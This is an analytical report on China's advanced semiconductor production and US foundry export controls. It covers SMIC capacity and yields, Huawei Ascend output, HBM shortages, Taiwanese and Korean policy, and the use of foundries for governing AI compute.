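smallest spacing = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k depends on how well the foundry has tuned its process. It cannot go below 0.25, and about 0.28 is a realistic limit in production. The best machines without EUV have a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35:

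2 × 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 80 nm

The finest wires in a 7 nm process are about 40 nm apart ("7 nm" is only a name), so these machines can't print them in one exposure. EUV machines can, because they use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

A foundry without EUV builds up the pattern in several rounds. In one method, it prints and etches every other line with one mask, then prints the rest in the gaps with a second. Another method starts with lines 80 nm apart. The foundry coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines. Each line leaves two walls of film, and the walls are 40 nm apart. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 20 nm. The result is always parallel lines, which the foundry then has to cut to length with more masks.

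TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018, so the approach works, but it is expensive because every round takes up machines and adds another chance that dust, uneven etching or misalignment will ruin the chip. Each round must line up with the previous ones. Heise online reports that ASML is not allowed to sell China machines that align layers more accurately than 1.5 nm, although its best machines are accurate to less than 1 nm. If the wires and gaps are 20 nm wide, an error of 1.5 nm narrows a gap by 7.5%, and the errors from several rounds can add up.

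The number of rounds grows as the spacing shrinks. TSMC adopted EUV widely at 5 nm, while SMIC has to continue without it. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a news article reposted on an industry forum, gave an expected yield of about 30% for SMIC's 5 nm process and a price about 50% above TSMC's. This is weak evidence, but a low yield and a higher price are what one would expect from the method.

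SMIC also takes longer to produce chips. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a new wafer into finished Ascend processors, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC. Extra capacity that SMIC starts using in January may therefore produce no AI processors until September.

### From wafers to processors

Yield, the share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects are spread randomly over the wafer, a common approximation is:

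yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × die area)

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processors work. That implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimeter. The table applies the same defect rate to the dies in Huawei's AI processors, on a standard 300 mm wafer:

| Die | Area, mm² | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
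| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |

This probably explains why the two dies in Huawei's 2026 processor, the Ascend 950, are much smaller than the two in the 910C. The 910C could use the large dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo, but the 950 depends on SMIC. With the smaller dies, Huawei gets more than three times as many working dies from each wafer, and twice as much working silicon.

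A year's output is then:

processors = 12 × wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield × share that survives packaging ÷ dies per processor

Suppose SMIC devotes 10,000 wafers a month to the Ascend 950 and 80% of the processors survive packaging. Then the result depends on yield as follows:

| Yield | Ascend 950s per year |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 million |
| 35% | 2.4 million |
| 50% | 3.4 million |
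| 70% | 4.8 million |

SMIC could more than double its output of AI chips without buying more machines if it raised the yield from 20% to 50%. Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows the true figure. According to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*, Bloomberg reported a yield of only 20% for Cambricon's main processors. Tom's Hardware points out that some of the failed dies could still go into slower products. Chinese designers routinely use failed dies this way.

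### Estimates of capacity and output for 2026

Published estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ by a factor of about three. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these figures conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February 2026 Nikkei report that gives a figure of fewer than 20,000 wafers for the whole country, apparently per month, and a target of 100,000 within one to two years.

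Part of the difference may come from comparing installed capacity with actual production, or from different definitions of "advanced". Even the higher figure is a small part of SMIC's business. The company reported a total capacity of about 1.12 million 200 mm wafers a month at the end of September 2026 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*), equal to roughly 500,000 of the 300 mm wafers used for advanced chips. Patel and colleagues' 60,000 would be 12% of that 300 mm equivalent.

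Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2026 also vary:

| Estimate | Processors in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | Ascend 910Cs that Chinese-made HBM could support |
| Bloomberg, 2025 | 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all models | Huawei's plans |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 1 million, or 2 million in a high scenario | Assumptions at or above the top of public estimates |
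| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | Model of memory supplies |

The Bloomberg figures come from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, published the third estimate in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

The lowest and highest rows conflict less than they seem. Epoch AI expects only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million processors in its estimate to use Chinese-made HBM, which is close to what Patel and colleagues predicted. It expects the rest to use older foreign HBM, smuggled HBM or a slower type of memory.

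Epoch AI compares companies by converting each chip's performance on paper into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a processor from 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal about 23 million, so Huawei's total is 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the figure reaches only 6%. It is 4% in McGuire's high scenario for 2026, which assumes more chips from both companies.

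Other Chinese designers add little to this. Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to TechRadar. If all of them matched its Siyuan 590, which has about 80% of the performance of an Nvidia A100, they would be equivalent to about 126,000 H100s, or half a percent of Nvidia's output. Cambricon will probably miss that target. At its average price in 2025, its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 corresponds to only about 190,000 chips and cards.

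Comparisons on paper tend to overstate how well Huawei's chips perform, because its software is less mature and programmers find it harder to use the chips fully. But they may understate what Huawei can do by connecting thousands of processors in one system, though the company hasn't published enough data for outsiders to judge.

### Memory first, then wafers

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on how many of its best processors Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every die that China's most advanced factories could produce. With Chinese-made HBM alone, they expected 300,000 at most.

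China's foreign supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came mostly from Samsung. BIS announced controls on advanced HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues say Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of China's stockpile. As with the Huawei rule of May 2020, the grace period let the buyer stockpile. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

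The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to replace it. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The company is not short of money. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan, seven times as much as a year earlier, which its chief executive attributed to more production and high memory prices (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). High prices for ordinary memory may give CXMT a reason to convert its lines to HBM more slowly.

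Huawei's designs reflect the shortage of HBM. One version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, uses memory other than HBM, with 40% of the HBM version's bandwidth. Epoch AI expects the 950PR to make up half of Huawei's output in 2026. The chip is better suited to processing the user's input, the first stage of running a model, than to generating the answer word by word.

China's negotiators also seem to consider memory the more urgent problem. According to Patel and colleagues, in trade talks in 2025 they asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask it to restore access to TSMC or allow sales of lithography machines.

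A rough calculation supports the view that Huawei has enough logic dies. At the 35% yield in the example above, SMIC would need about 4,500 wafers a month to make all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects for 2026. At a 20% yield, it would need 7,800. The 910Cs would add about 6,300 if SMIC made all their dies at the same defect rate, but Huawei could take some of those dies from its stock of TSMC-made ones.

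Phone processors also use a large share of these wafers. If Huawei needs 40 million a year the size of the Kirin 9020, making them would take another 10,400 wafers a month. Together with the AI processors, that would use all the capacity in Nikkei's figure of 20,000 wafers a month, but only about a third of Patel and colleagues' 60,000. Reports that China's advanced lines are full therefore fit the lower figure better, unless yields are much worse than in the example or other customers use far more wafers than is publicly known.

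### Who gets the wafers

Designers other than Huawei are short of wafers as well as memory. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call limited capacity at SMIC a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. The Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer reported on November 28, 2026, in *With Overseas Foundries Restricted, Who Will Take the Returning Orders?*, that domestic foundries had already allotted nearly all their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027. Lin Meibing, an analyst it interviewed, expects substantial new capacity only in the second half and considers HBM the industry's worst bottleneck, ahead of advanced manufacturing.

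China's central and local governments have played key roles in determining how much advanced capacity each chip designer receives, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, which relays Nikkei Asia's reporting. A supply-chain source told Economic Observer that Huawei would deliver the largest share of Chinese AI chips in 2027 and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, the second largest, with the rest spread among other designers. Those others include Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX, and there are no reliable public figures for how many wafers each of them gets.

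Even Huawei cannot meet demand, as it admitted at the event where it announced an earlier launch for its next processor (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The training version of that processor, the Ascend 960, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *Huawei Speeds Up the Release of Powerful AI Chips* (2026), from the Russian publisher Open Systems. The earlier launch gives customers a better chip sooner, but it doesn't increase the supply of memory or wafers.

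SMIC cannot expand quickly either. Economic Observer reports that it used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and slowed work on its own engineering and research wafers to make room for urgent orders. That may delay improvements in yield. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the most sought-after machines take 16 to 24 months to arrive and the scarcest take longer. SMIC's capital spending fell to $1.09 billion that quarter because equipment was late. The company expects the supply of AI chips to remain tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista (2026), in *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

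Zhao blamed the delays on a worldwide rush to build factories. Export controls on equipment limit China further, and they matter more than the rush at advanced nodes. Without them, the foundry rules would mostly move orders from Taiwan to Shanghai, where SMIC could spend the proceeds on the same machines that TSMC uses. The equipment controls keep the replacement for TSMC smaller and less advanced.

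Export controls on chipmaking equipment have large gaps. Patel and colleagues write that the rules still allow older ASML machines that can make 7 nm chips to go to China, even to some SMIC factories. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch suppliers from its new equipment rules and waits for their governments to follow, which can take six months or never happen. Chinese factories use that time to order years' worth of machines. Chinese toolmakers are making progress in etching and coating, but according to heise online, China's own lithography machines are suitable only for 28 nm and older processes.

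### What designers said after November 19

When TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries in November 2026, several Chinese designers tried to reassure investors. Biren claimed to have replaced its foreign suppliers. According to Yicai Global, Iluvatar CoreX said that its operations were normal and that it had close partnerships with several domestic suppliers, while Enflame, another Shanghai designer of AI chips, said it was working with domestic partners "to develop" chips for data centers. Enflame's wording suggests that at least some of these chips were not yet in production.

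Designers of less powerful chips had another way to keep using TSMC. A Chinese designer can ask BIS to classify a chip in advance, and TSMC can still make it if BIS finds that the controls don't apply. Economic Observer reported that this option remained available after the November rule. ASR Microelectronics, which designs wireless chips, denied that TSMC had stopped making its products below 12 nm and said that chips BIS had classified as exempt were unaffected. SigmaStar, which designs chips for security cameras, said that its existing advanced chips had classifications and that it was applying for new ones.

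| Designer | Known position in late November 2026 | Dependence on TSMC or Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Biren | Domestic manufacturing and packaging | Little, if its account is complete |
| MetaX | A supply-chain source says its C600 series has mostly moved to a domestic foundry | Probably low for the C600, unclear for other products |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Several domestic partners, not named | Unclear |
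| Enflame | Developing chips with domestic partners | Probably still significant |
| ASR and SigmaStar | BIS has classified their existing advanced chips | High, but lawful |
| ByteDance and Baidu's Kunlun | Samsung has suspended some deliveries | High |

The new rule had little legal effect on Biren, Cambricon and Moore Threads because of their footnote 4 designations. But Moore Threads' shares fell 8% on November 19, and Biren's fell 25% on November 25. Investors may have doubted what the companies said about their suppliers. They may also have realized that every designer forced out of TSMC or Samsung would compete for the same capacity at Chinese foundries.

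Flagship phone processors made at 3 nm would be larger and slower and use more power if SMIC made them. Moving other chips to SMIC takes months, even once it has capacity for them. One source told Economic Observer that some Chinese AI-chip designers were still trying to get capacity at Samsung after the rule took effect, which suggests that SMIC could not meet their needs.

### Did the cut-off build SMIC?

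Critics argue that the export controls gave Chinese foundries the customers and money they had lacked. Until 2020 HiSilicon, China's best chip designer, placed its most advanced orders with TSMC. SMIC now has what James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, calls a captive market, and it can raise its prices. SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.19 billion, more than in the whole of 2019, and 90.8% of it came from China (Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Huawei has also invested billions of dollars in factories that it had little reason to build while it could use TSMC.

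Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and a second, larger one in October 2019, before the foundry rule for Huawei existed. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government never let ASML deliver it. On this view, China would have built advanced factories eventually, and restrictions on equipment hold it back. McGuire argues that Huawei's weak roadmap is evidence that the controls work.

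SMIC would have grown after 2020 under either account, so its growth does not show which one is right. Much of the recent growth also comes from older nodes. Zhao credited the strong third quarter to chips that support AI processors, such as power-management and controller chips, which foundries generally make at those nodes.

Designers' behavior when they had a choice is more informative, and it supports the critics. Huawei, Biren and Cambricon all used TSMC until they lost access, and whoever ordered the Sophgo dies went to considerable trouble to get them from Taiwan. These customers seem unlikely to have accepted SMIC's lower yields voluntarily. Beijing could have forced them to, but had not done so before 2020.

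The memory maker CXMT grew for most of its rise without a captive market, because American rules did not cut its customers off from foreign suppliers until the HBM controls at the end of 2024. It still came within a couple of years of the leading makers of ordinary memory, with state money, engineers hired from its rivals and good access to foreign equipment. This suggests that China can build a strong chip company without a captive market if it can buy the machines, although memory is a different business from logic and the evidence may not carry over.

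SMIC's technical record also supports the case for equipment controls. The company has had eager customers since 2020 and plenty of money more recently, but its best process in 2026 is only moderately denser than the one TSMC introduced in 2018. Late deliveries now limit its spending more than a lack of funds.

The cut-off therefore probably brought forward demand for SMIC's advanced processes, while the equipment controls have limited SMIC's ability to meet it. The November rule will test this further by moving more orders to Chinese foundries when SMIC has little spare capacity. The critics will have the better case if SMIC and Huawei's factories reach anything like 100,000 advanced wafers a month by 2028 with decent yields. But if orders keep piling up while the equipment remains unavailable, the foundry rules will have hurt Chinese designers more than they helped Chinese foundries.

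## Which governments can use foundry access, and against whom

So far, only the United States has used foundry access as an export control on a large scale. TSMC and Samsung began suspending Chinese orders within days of the November 2026 US rule, although neither company is American and US officials cannot search a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. Those two governments have authority over the factories on their own territory, and China has authority over the designers who send orders to them.

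### Why foundries abroad obey Washington

BIS can fine a foreign company, but an order denying it American goods is a greater threat. A foundry under such an order could not lawfully buy American machines or parts for the ones it has. TSMC would also risk losing its North American customers, which provided about three quarters of its revenue in 2025, compared with about a tenth from Chinese companies.

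Samsung is also vulnerable because it makes memory chips in Xi'an and needs BIS's permission to send American tools there. In 2025 BIS revoked the standing permission for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories, then replaced it with annual approvals, so both companies now have to stay on good terms with BIS.

SMIC, which is already on the Entity List and has few American customers, is much less exposed to these threats.

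### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article mainly about finance and the internet. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate because large hubs attract users and become more useful as they grow. A government can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and institutions able to use that authority. It can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or close the hub to an adversary, which they call the chokepoint effect.

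One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, which it could do because SWIFT kept a copy at a data center in Virginia. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

Foundries are at least as concentrated as the theory requires, but TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan. The United States has authority over them through other hubs, the makers of chipmaking tools and design software, and that authority would weaken if TSMC could replace those suppliers.

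The chokepoint effect is easy to see. Huawei lost access to TSMC within four months of the May 2020 rule, and Baikal found no comparable foundry. The panopticon effect is much weaker. TSMC sees its customers' layouts, but BIS usually does not. When dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo reached Huawei, the public evidence came from a laboratory that opened a finished processor. The quarterly reports that BIS introduced in 2025 do not cover Chinese designers.

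Cutting a designer off from a foundry also makes the designer harder to monitor. Cambricon, for example, has said nothing about its new foundry. BIS will learn more about some Chinese designs from license applications under the November 2026 rule, but the applications won't cover designs that go to SMIC instead.

### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan has the simplest legal power over TSMC because it can regulate any factory on its territory. Apart from its 2022 limits on chips for Russia, it made little use of this power until 2025.

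In June 2025, Taiwan added 601 organizations to its own export control list, including Huawei and SMIC. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to send them controlled high-tech goods. This changed little for TSMC, which had said it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but it mattered more to Taiwanese companies that supply materials and construction services to Chinese chip factories.

Three months later, Taiwan used chips in a dispute of its own. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it to leave Pretoria, the capital. On September 23, Taiwan announced that 47 types of chip-related products would need approval before export to South Africa. It suspended the measure two days later, saying South Africa had asked for talks. South Africa had pointed out that it supplies platinum-group metals that chipmakers need.

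The restriction never took effect, so it shows little about how well such pressure works. It also concerned finished chips that South African companies buy, not chips they design. But it shows that Taiwan is willing to threaten to cut off a country's chip supply without an American request, at least when that country has few ways to retaliate.

Taiwan's larger plans come from its trade agreement with the United States, which commits Taiwan to prevent others from undermining American export controls. AIT and TECRO, the offices that represent the two sides in the absence of diplomatic relations, signed the agreement in February 2026. The table lists the provisions most relevant to foundries and their likely effects.

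| Taiwan's commitment | Likely effect on a foundry |
|---|---|
| Align its rules with the US direct product rule for semiconductors | An order that needs an American license could need a Taiwanese one too |
| Enforce export controls through criminal as well as administrative action | Managers could face prosecution at home |
| Allow controls on unlisted goods for national-security reasons, and controls on intangible technology | Taiwan could stop an order that no list covers, or restrict the transfer of design files |
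| Consult with Washington with a view to restricting dealings with Entity List companies | An American listing could gain force in Taiwanese law |

In return, the United States lowered its tariff on most Taiwanese goods to 15%. According to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, it also promised Taiwan preferential treatment in any tariffs on chips, taking into account how closely Taiwan aligns on security. Access to the American market therefore gives Washington influence over Taiwan's government as well as TSMC.

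Taiwan has been slow to turn these commitments into law. Unauthorized exports of AI chips to China were not a crime in Taiwan as of June 2026, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. The government was considering controls on sales to every customer in China instead of only to listed companies, according to the Korean news site iNews24. A week later, economy minister Kung Ming-hsin told legislators that the ministry had begun work on amendments but needed to agree on them with other departments, including those for national security and finance (TechNews).

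By October Taiwan planned to add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. Smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*). In November the ministry was still planning to align its rules with the direct product rule (Chuang (2026), *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). The wider controls were still a plan on December 6, when the ministry said it was studying them and discussing them with companies (Stan (2026), *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*).

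The immediate target is Nvidia hardware that passes through Taiwan, not foundry orders. In August 2026, prosecutors charged nine people with using false paperwork to send 74 servers with Nvidia chips to China through Japan and Indonesia. TrendForce relays the point that TSMC is already barred from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, while existing rules do little to stop finished servers from reaching China.

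Taiwan would go further if it aligned its controls with the direct product rule. TSMC would then need Taiwan's permission even if a later American president relaxed the rule. Taiwan would also be committing itself to Washington's decisions. A Taiwanese researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) recommends closing gaps left by American listings from before 2022, but opposes copying every listing automatically.

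### South Korea leaves Samsung's orders to Washington

South Korea has not announced an equivalent of Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC. Samsung's November suspensions followed the American rule, and there is no sign that the South Korean government ordered them. South Korea did adopt controls on Russia in 2022, and the United States exempted it from the Russia direct product rules in return.

South Korea's own restrictions focus on keeping manufacturing knowledge at home. Companies need approval to transfer designated technologies abroad, and prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with taking memory technology to China. In its diplomacy on American chip controls, the government has largely tried to keep Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories running. These factories give it a reason not to provoke Washington or Beijing by adding controls of its own.

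### China could keep its designers away from TSMC

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that China's commerce ministry was asking companies about a ban that would be imposed by the chip designers' own government. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), officials asked whether to bar TSMC and other foreign companies from producing advanced chips designed by companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. The stated purpose of the wider package was to keep strategic technology from moving overseas.

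Shilov (2026) noted in *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* that the ministry had not decided on a ban at the time. He reported in *China cracks down on copycat chip designs with new regulations and penalties* (2026) that new Chinese rules on chip design in August left TSMC and Samsung available to Chinese companies.

In October, China published a draft revision of its list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The draft covers design technologies for 2.5D AI chips, in which dies sit side by side on a shared base, and 3D AI chips, in which dies are stacked (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). Most AI processors with HBM use 2.5D packaging, so the restriction could matter a lot if officials treat sending a layout to TSMC as exporting design technology. The published accounts don't make clear whether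 they would. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the chip items as restricted, and companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the required procedure.

If China banned its chip designers from using TSMC, SMIC would get more orders, but it already has more than it can fill. The designers would lose TSMC's better process and have no replacement. The ban would make more sense as a way to protect designs, or as preparation for a time when Chinese foundries have spare capacity. It would also weaken Washington's position in negotiations, because renewed access to TSMC would not help designers whose own government forbids them to use it.

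Much of this became hypothetical under the November 2026 rule, because a Chinese ban would now mainly affect advanced chips that BIS had licensed or classified as exempt.

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but named none (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). It has several legal tools, including new supply-chain security rules that, according to the law firm CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* (2026), could be used to punish foreign companies for reducing their reliance on China.

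Beijing could penalize TSMC's factory in Nanjing, but retaliating against TSMC could hurt Chinese designers, who use that factory and the company's older processes in Taiwan. China has more leverage with products that others cannot easily get elsewhere. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese packaging plant. Carmakers in several countries soon faced shortages.

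### The objection to controls on foreign-made goods

A country's laws normally apply to what happens on its territory and to its own citizens and companies. When TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, the United States has neither connection. The direct product rule relies instead on the American origin of the machines and software used to make the chip. Critics object that this lets a country regulate foreign companies indefinitely because they use a tool it once sold to them or to someone else.

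European governments objected in 1982, when the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that international law does not give a country authority over the people who hold them abroad. A Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, a subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its equipment despite the American ban. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

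The United States defends its foundry controls by arguing that, because it may refuse to sell TSMC a machine, it may also sell the machine on the condition that TSMC does not use it for Huawei. American law expressly allows BIS to control what foreigners do with items under US jurisdiction. The United States also argues that countries may act abroad to protect their security. When China challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, the United States replied that the organization was not the right place to judge national-security measures.

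The argument from conditions of sale is reasonable for machines that TSMC bought after May 2020. It is weaker for older machines, because TSMC had already bought them when BIS changed the conditions. It is weaker still for Japanese or Dutch machines that merely derive from American technology, since the buyer may never have dealt with an American company.

China also weakened its objection by adopting the same kind of rule. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if their makers had used certain Chinese technology. A month later it suspended these rules for one year as part of a trade truce.

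The legal dispute has had little practical effect on foundries because the governments that host them have not resisted. In 1982 European courts and ministers backed companies that defied the ban. Taiwan has instead promised to write a similar rule into its own law. If it does, the objection will be much weaker for TSMC, because Taiwan is entitled to regulate its own factories.

### Few signs that suppliers are removing American technology

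A rule based on American technology gives foreign companies a reason to avoid that technology. For example, after the United States tightened controls on satellite parts in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space offered satellites that it said contained no controlled American parts, and some of them flew on Chinese rockets. The company dropped the product line in 2013 after American authorities found that components it had bought as unrestricted were controlled.

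A foundry that replaced 90% of its American equipment would still need the same licenses, because one essential American machine is enough to trigger the rule. To escape the rule, it would have to replace every remaining machine without harming its yield, and its customers would still want American design software. TSMC would be risking its American business for a much smaller Chinese business, worth about a tenth of its revenue.

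TSMC said in 2020 that it was not trying to build an advanced line without American content, and its later choices fit that statement. In August 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that the company was removing Chinese equipment from its 2 nm lines, partly because American legislation might penalize foundries that used it.

Toolmakers outside the United States have a stronger incentive to redesign their machines to escape American law, since China is one of their largest markets. There is little public evidence that they have done so, and it would be hard. ASML, for instance, makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. In December 2024 BIS also extended its rules to some equipment just because it contains a chip made with American tools, as almost any modern machine does. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, so their companies have more to gain from influencing their own governments'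 rules than from replacing parts.

Chinese companies are the clear exception. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. The evidence so far suggests that companies replace American technology after they lose it or when their government makes them, but not just because they fear losing it.

### American designers use the same factories

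Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm also depend on TSMC, mostly on its factories in Taiwan. Taiwan's government could legally cut them off, but it relies on the United States for weapons and trade, and losing these customers would ruin TSMC. The government uses a milder control, limiting which processes TSMC may take abroad. Taiwanese officials said in late 2025 that overseas factories should stay two generations behind the best process in Taiwan. Such a limit would keep American designers dependent on Taiwan for their newest chips.

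China cannot order TSMC to refuse an American customer, but it could stop deliveries to everyone by blockading or attacking Taiwan. Unlike US export controls, such a stoppage could not target particular customers, and China would lose TSMC's chips too. Even if China invaded successfully, it probably could not keep the factories running for long, because they need foreign parts, chemicals and engineers.

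American export rules are a more immediate source of disruption. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing in early December 2026 that it was re-evaluating some shipments in Taiwan to check that they complied with those rules, and Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1% on the next trading day, as Stan reports. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese server makers to pause shipments, though Asus and Compal said their operations were normal.

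TSMC's factories in Arizona cover only part of the risk. The first factory has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, including dies for Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Nvidia's newer Rubin processors use a 3 nm process, which TSMC planned to introduce at its second Arizona factory in 2027, with 2 nm to follow by the end of the decade. TSMC said in 2022 that the first two factories together would make more than 600,000 wafers a year when complete. That is about 3.5% of the company's total 2024 capacity, which it put at about 17 million wafers, though the factories' share of advanced capacity would be higher.

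Samsung in Texas and Intel in Arizona add some advanced capacity. More should follow from the January 2026 trade deal, in which Taiwanese companies agreed to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI capacity (Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade* (2026)).

Even with wafers made in the United States, American chip designers would still depend on suppliers in Asia. The first Blackwell wafers from Arizona had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and Amkor's plant in Arizona was not due to begin packaging chips until 2028. Designers would also need South Korean memory and the Taiwanese companies that assemble most of the world's AI servers.

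*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that the United States would be much more vulnerable if China ended its dependence on Taiwanese factories before the United States did. Foundry controls may add to that risk, because every Chinese designer that moves to SMIC gives Beijing one less reason to want TSMC's factories to keep running. China still relies heavily on those factories, because its phone and computer makers buy TSMC-made processors from MediaTek, Qualcomm and other foreign designers.

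## What foundry control can and cannot do for governing AI compute

The foundry rules are one example of compute governance, the attempt to influence AI development through control or knowledge of the chips it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for it. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power, but only computing power comes from a physical object. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, while a chip that is busy with one user's work is unavailable to others.

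A government might want to act before a model exists because training is much easier to notice than misuse afterward. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy of the finished model may take only a few dozen, and thieves can steal the file that contains the model.

The argument rests on four properties of AI chips. The fabless model contributes to them unequally:

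| Property | Meaning | What the fabless model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Large AI data centers use dozens of megawatts and fill buildings the size of several football fields | Very little |
| Excludability | Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it | A foundry can refuse to make new chips, but has no hold on those it has delivered |
| Quantifiability | Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections | A foundry can count dies and measure their area, but not their final performance |
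| Concentration | Few companies can make the most advanced chips | A great deal, because competing designers share the same factories |

Sastry and colleagues estimate that TSMC did about 90% of contract chip manufacturing at 10 nm and below in 2020, and Samsung did the rest. If Nvidia, AMD and Apple each ran their own factories, a government would have to supervise all of them.

The fabless model also splits the information a regulator needs among several companies. The designer knows how fast a chip is, the foundry knows how many dies it made, the packaging company knows how many processors came out, and a distributor may be the only one who knows where they went. This makes it easier to deceive any one company, but it leaves separate records that an investigator can compare. A company that designs and manufactures its own chips could falsify all of these records, and Huawei will be in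 that position if its own factories succeed.

### Five ways to use a foundry

A government that wants to govern AI through foundries could have them do five things. The last column shows how American rules treated each one in early December 2026.

| Use | What the foundry can see | What it would have to report | Required today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse customers | The customer's name, the design and the order | Refused orders, so that other foundries can recognize the buyer | Refusal, yes, if the order needs a license and has none |
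| Verify identity | Company records, payments, delivery addresses | Owners and end users, as far as it can find them | Yes, most formally for authorized designers |
| Count AI dies | Wafers started, dies per wafer, test results | Every AI die, its designer and who received it | Only for authorized designers |
| Require security features | The circuit layout, but not software added later | Which features each design contains | No |
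| Allocate capacity | Its order book and production schedule | Which orders a shipment would displace | The exporter must certify this for some chips going to China; the foundry need not |

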